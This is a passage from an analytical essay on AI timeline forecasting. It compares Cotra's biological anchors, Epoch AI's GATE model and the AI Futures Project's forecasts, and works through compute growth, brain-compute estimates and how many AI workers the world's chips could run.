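To turn a compute requirement into a date, Cotra had to estimate how fast developers' resources would grow. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combining these assumptions with the weighted anchors, she got an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

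By February 2026, when Alexander reviewed the forecast, most people who follow the subject thought a median of about 2050 was much too late, and the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040. To explain the gap, Alexander looked at "effective compute", which is the compute used in the largest training runs multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but between 2020 and 2025 it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

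Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in Cotra's forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra expected them to make each FLOP 1.3 times as effective every year, but the actual figure was three times. The forecast also implied that compute itself would grow about 2.8 times a year, and it grew 3.6 times. Over six years, the forecast growth in effective compute of 3.6 times a year multiplies it by about 2,200, while the actual growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by 1.5 million.

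Cotra had said that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress part of the forecast. She started from Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers, then lengthened the halving time because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow benchmark than towards a transformative model. Alexander reports that later research suggested the opposite, with algorithms improving faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a still faster recent rate, with the compute needed to match existing models falling 16- to 60-fold a year.

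John Crox tested how much the growth rates mattered by putting Epoch AI's measurements into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. The median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

### Whether the brain figure mattered

The training estimate changes more than proportionally with the brain's estimated speed, because a model that needs more compute to run also has more parameters and needs more data. If the brain figure is ten times lower, F falls by a factor of 10 and the amount of data by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, so training compute falls by a factor of about 63.

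The table shows how much this changes the dates. Each date is calculated by starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assuming that effective compute grows at a constant rate until it reaches the requirement. Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own dates are later than those in the middle column. The dates in the last column are too early if spending growth slows, as it eventually must.

| Requirement | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
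|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon, brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon, brain at 10^14 FLOP/s | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon, brain at 10^16 FLOP/s | 2044 | 2033 |
| Medium horizon, brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 2047 | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution anchor | 2052 | 2037 |

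Correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's compute moves it by three or four years at the slower growth rate and by about two at the faster one. This fits Alexander's observation that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. When available compute grows tenfold every year, a large error in the requirement shifts the date by only a few years.

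But the brain figure matters too. Carlsmith's full range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, moves the date by 13 years in the middle column, more than the growth rate does. The error in the growth rate is also the only one anybody can check so far, because nobody has trained a transformative model and so nobody knows whether 3×10^34 FLOP was a good estimate of the compute needed in 2020. Alexander judges the forecast against what informed people now expect, and Crox's 2030 is itself a forecast that keeps much of the original framework. If the date turns out to be 2028 or 2040, the requirement may also have been wrong by several orders of magnitude.

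There is already some evidence that it was too high. Cotra thought the lifetime anchor could most plausibly come true if a model needed only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and learned over horizons of a few seconds. She thought such a small model was quite unlikely to be enough, because it would have to be much more efficient than a brain. The 70-billion-parameter model above uses about 4×10^11 FLOP/s at human reading speed, and it learns mainly by predicting the next token. Leading models may be larger, but even one ten times that size would use 2,500 times less than Cotra's 10^16.

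Developers have therefore got most of their results so far from models far smaller than the one she described, trained on far more text than any person reads. These models often make up for their small size by writing out thousands of words of reasoning, so a subjective second is a less useful unit for them than it was for GPT-3. Progress with them may also stall before they become transformative, and a model closer to 10^16 FLOP per subjective second might then be needed.

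Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. An upper bound only requires a brain figure that is high enough. For example, a forecaster who accepts the evolution anchor as a ceiling can argue that AI will arrive by the time developers can afford 10^41 FLOP in 2020 terms. This argument holds only if compute and algorithms keep improving for long enough and 2020-style training works at that scale, but it doesn't require knowing how many operations a human brain performs.

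## The GATE and AI Futures models: which compute figures recent forecasts use

By 2025, forecasters could measure the performance of AI systems and the world's supply of chips, so they had less need to reason from the brain. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI investment changes the world economy, still uses Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, to estimate how much compute an AI worker needs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses no brain figure and extrapolates from the performance of existing systems.

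### What training and running compute each determine

In *GATE*, the size of the largest training run determines which of the economy's tasks AI can do, and the compute available for running AI determines how much of each task it does. *GATE* measures both in effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms.

In the GATE model, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. That share begins to rise when the largest training run reaches about 3×10^30 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points. The share reaches 100% at 3×10^36 FLOP, a requirement based on Cotra's biological anchors.

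The number of "digital workers" on a task is the running compute used for it in a year, divided by the compute one worker needs in a year. For the easiest task, Epoch AI chose reading printed characters. An early program used about a million FLOP per character, so reading 20 characters a second takes nearly 10^15 FLOP a year. That yearly total equals about 3×10^7 FLOP/s and is unrelated to Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. The hardest tasks need 10^24 FLOP a year, a billion times more, and a task halfway up the logarithmic scale needs about 3×10^19.

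Only the figure for the hardest tasks comes directly from an estimate of the brain's compute. But Cotra's anchors also start from Carlsmith's brain estimate, so if Carlsmith is wrong, the model's training requirement is probably wrong too.

### Why Epoch AI raised Carlsmith's figure

A year has about 3.2×10^7 seconds, so 10^15 FLOP/s is about 3×10^22 FLOP a year. Epoch AI then raised this to 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s. The only reason *GATE* gives for the increase is that the brain "is known to be highly efficient".

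The brain's low energy use is a weak reason to raise Carlsmith's figure, because it doesn't show how many FLOP a machine needs to match the brain. Raising the figure for this reason may also count the same inefficiency twice, as Byrnes said of Cotra's factor of 1,000.

A better argument for some increase is that Carlsmith assumed the machine would have the right software, which developers in 2025 didn't have. The 10^24 figure could be an estimate of the compute needed with 2025 methods. This fits the model's use of effective compute, in which better algorithms reduce the physical compute each worker needs. But Epoch AI gives no evidence that the software gap is a factor of 30 rather than 3 or 3,000, and it allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

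The conversion to a yearly figure also ignores working hours. A brain runs for 8,760 hours a year, but a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. A machine that worked at human speed without stopping would do the work of more than four people. Over 2,000 hours, Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 7×10^21 FLOP, so the model's yearly figure is about 140 times higher.

### How many workers the world's chips could run

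Running compute matters most when estimating how many human-equivalent workers the world's chips could support. Epoch AI measures the world's supply by comparing each chip with Nvidia's H100. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 2×10^15 FLOP/s. This is about twice the speed used in *GATE*, because chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers.

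*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 60 very large sites together had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million H100s, or 8.7×10^22 FLOP/s.

The total may be too high, because some of these sites were still under construction. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, which would have brought that figure to about 32 million by July. Using this lower total would reduce the worker numbers below by about a quarter.

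| FLOP/s per worker | Workers, all chips at top speed | Workers, a tenth of that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8.7 billion | 870 million |
| 10^15 | 87 million | 8.7 million |
| 3×10^16 (Carlsmith's figure as raised by Epoch AI) | 2.7 million | 270,000 |
| 10^17 | 870,000 | 87,000 |

The last column is more realistic because chips rarely reach their top speed and developers need many of them for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute to serve users. Epoch AI's economic model also cuts the world's theoretical capacity to a tenth.

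The world's labour force is about 3.6 billion people. At 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, the chips of 2026 could in principle run more than twice that many AI workers, but at 10^17 they could run only one for every 4,000 human workers. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's compute moved Cotra's dates by a few years, but here it changes the number of AI workers tenfold. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it would take about two and a half years to make up for such an error.

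FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure of how many workers a chip can run, because memory and the links between chips are often the bottleneck. Epoch AI now has an index of chip performance that includes both. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit compute.

### What a current model uses for a day's work

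One could instead estimate the number of workers from the compute that AI systems use to do people's work. This would estimate the compute needed with known methods, without using a figure for the brain. However, leading developers seldom publish the size of their models or the number of tokens a task takes. The table gives two illustrative estimates for a software job that takes a person eight hours.

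| | Lower | Higher | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 7×10^10 | 7×10^11 | Inferred: Min's 70-billion-parameter example, and ten times that |
| FLOP per token | 1.4×10^11 | 1.4×10^12 | Standard rule of 2 FLOP per parameter |
| Tokens read and written per attempt | 1 million | 10 million | Assumed |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 50% | Assumed: the rate used to measure task length |
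| FLOP per completed job | 3×10^17 | 3×10^19 | Calculated |
| FLOP per second of human work replaced | 10^13 | 10^15 | Calculated |

The last row shows the compute for a completed job divided by the 28,800 seconds the person would have taken. The model may finish much sooner, which makes its FLOP/s higher but doesn't change the compute for the job. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the extra compute needed to look back over a long text, so the true figures could be higher.

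One can avoid guessing the number of tokens by calculating how many a model could process with the compute a brain uses in eight hours. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3×10^19 FLOP in that time. A 70-billion-parameter model could read and write 200 million tokens with that much compute, and a model ten times larger could process 20 million. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the smaller model could process only 2 million tokens.

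Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and had around a billion users. If half the chips served those users, each user got an average of at most roughly 1.7×10^12 FLOP/s. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do a day's worth of that computation in two and a half minutes.

At the table's lower figure, the world's chips could do the work of about 9 billion people. But this estimate covers only jobs that a model can finish in half of its attempts. People also do jobs that no model can yet do, and those may need a larger model or many more tokens.

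### Using running compute in place of training

A system can sometimes make up for less training by doing more computation when it runs. A chess program can search deeper, and a language model can write out a long chain of reasoning or produce many answers and choose the best. *GATE* describes this trade with a formula:

capability = training compute × (running multiplier)^(1/m)

The running multiplier is how many times more compute the system uses on each task. Capability is measured in FLOP, as the size of the training run that would perform as well without the extra running compute. The default value of m is 2, so 100 times as much running compute has the same effect as ten times as much training compute. The default maximum for the multiplier is 10^5, which is equivalent to about 316 times as much training compute.

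This brings forward the first system that can do everything. Training it would take about 10^34 FLOP instead of 3×10^36, which a developer would reach nearly two and a half years sooner if effective compute kept growing at its recent rate of 10.7 times a year. But each copy would then use 10^29 FLOP a year, so a single digital worker would need the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s, nearly all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

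Whether more training is worthwhile depends on how much work there is to do. If a developer stops at a tenth of the full training requirement of 3×10^36 FLOP, the hardest tasks take 100 times as much running compute, or 10^26 FLOP per worker per year. Completing the training would take about another 3×10^36 FLOP and save about 10^26 FLOP per worker-year. The savings would make up for the extra training compute only after about 30 billion worker-years, roughly eight years of work by everyone in today's labour force.

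These results depend on m and on the maximum multiplier, both of which Epoch AI took from earlier research on older systems. The training thresholds also look too high. Grok 4's training took 5×10^26 FLOP, which the largest multiplier would raise to about 1.6×10^29. That is still about 20 times too little to raise AI's share of tasks above the initial 10%. Yet AI systems already finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. This is evidence against the threshold, though it doesn't refute it, because software is a small part of the economy.

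Models that reason at length also make it harder to say which compute counts as training. A developer trains such a model by having it write long attempts at a problem and adjusting it according to which succeed. Writing an attempt takes the same computation as answering a customer, but it counts as training because the developer uses the result to change the model. Developers can also save a model's answers and train the next model on them. The training total for such a model therefore includes a lot of compute that would otherwise count as running it.

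Longer reasoning also increases demand for chips. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. But Shiller expects enough compute for most of the digital minds people will want, with hundreds of millions possible by the early 2030s. Both could be right, since Shiller is forecasting over decades and a shortage could be temporary.

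### The AI Futures Model's requirement without a brain

The AI Futures Project also uses effective compute, but it estimates the requirement by extrapolating how AI performance improves with it. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the project says that by 2025 this trend was better evidence than a comparison with the brain. It still thinks the brain-based forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil have held up surprisingly well compared with what others expected at the time. It reports that Epoch AI's model, with its median settings, predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

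Their first milestone is an "automated coder", a system that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The December 2025 version estimates the compute this requires from the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures that length by how long the tasks take people. The forecasters extend the trend in task length to the level they think an automated coder would need, and allow for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up its own development.

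This method requires two difficult guesses, one of which is how long a task an automated coder must be able to do. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his guess from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He estimates that the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Partly because measured progress was also faster, his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

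The other guess is whether each doubling of task length will be easier than the one before. An AI that could do tasks of any length would need infinitely many doublings, so the forecasters expect the doublings to speed up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises how much depends on this. Changing that one parameter, out of 33, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Carlsmith's whole range for the brain moved the medium-horizon date in Cotra's framework by 13 years at the growth rate she expected, so leaving out the brain replaced one large uncertainty with another at least as large.

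In August 2026, the forecasters added two other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer one called coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

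The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of at most 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. With the other two estimates unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and a value of 4 gives September 2027.

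Their other new measure is revenue. The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI company's yearly revenue to its models' capabilities, then guess what the revenue will be when an automated coder exists. This assumes companies earn more mainly because their models are better, but revenue can also rise because a company raises its prices or uses more chips to serve customers. Revenue is easier to observe than coding uplift, but nobody knows how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

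All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then.

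The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The evidence for faster progress is important, but the February date relies on futures that had been very unlikely in the model, and on a single-company estimate that METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

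### The first system, the number of copies and their price

Forecasting when the first human-level system will be built requires an estimate of the training compute needed with the methods available at the time. Running compute matters mainly if one copy is too expensive to run. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, a copy would need only about 50 H100s at top speed, which is no obstacle to an AI company. Running compute becomes an obstacle if developers use 10^5 times as much of it to make up for a small training run. The AI Futures Model is designed to forecast this date, and it uses the performance of existing systems to estimate how much compute is needed with known methods.

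The number of copies that can run depends on the compute needed to run each one with known methods, the number of chips, and the chips' memory. Until a system can do everything a person can, Carlsmith's figure can serve as an estimate of the compute needed to run each copy. After that, developers will be able to measure it directly.

The lowest cost a copy can eventually reach depends on the minimum compute for the work and the price of hardware. *GATE* assumes that one dollar of hardware in 2025 performs 10^18 FLOP a year. At 10^24 FLOP a year, the chips for one worker cost $1 million, but at Carlsmith's original figure they cost about $30,000. Epoch AI's increase therefore raises the cost of a worker from a level that could compete with most people's salaries to one far above them.

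In the longer run, that increase matters much less. By default, the model lets algorithms become up to 10,000 times more efficient and hardware up to 100,000 times cheaper per FLOP. At those limits, the chips for one worker would cost a tenth of a cent. Epoch AI calls its limit for algorithms highly speculative and considers anything from a 50-fold to a 100-million-fold gain. At the default limit for algorithms, a worker would need about 3×10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range for the brain.
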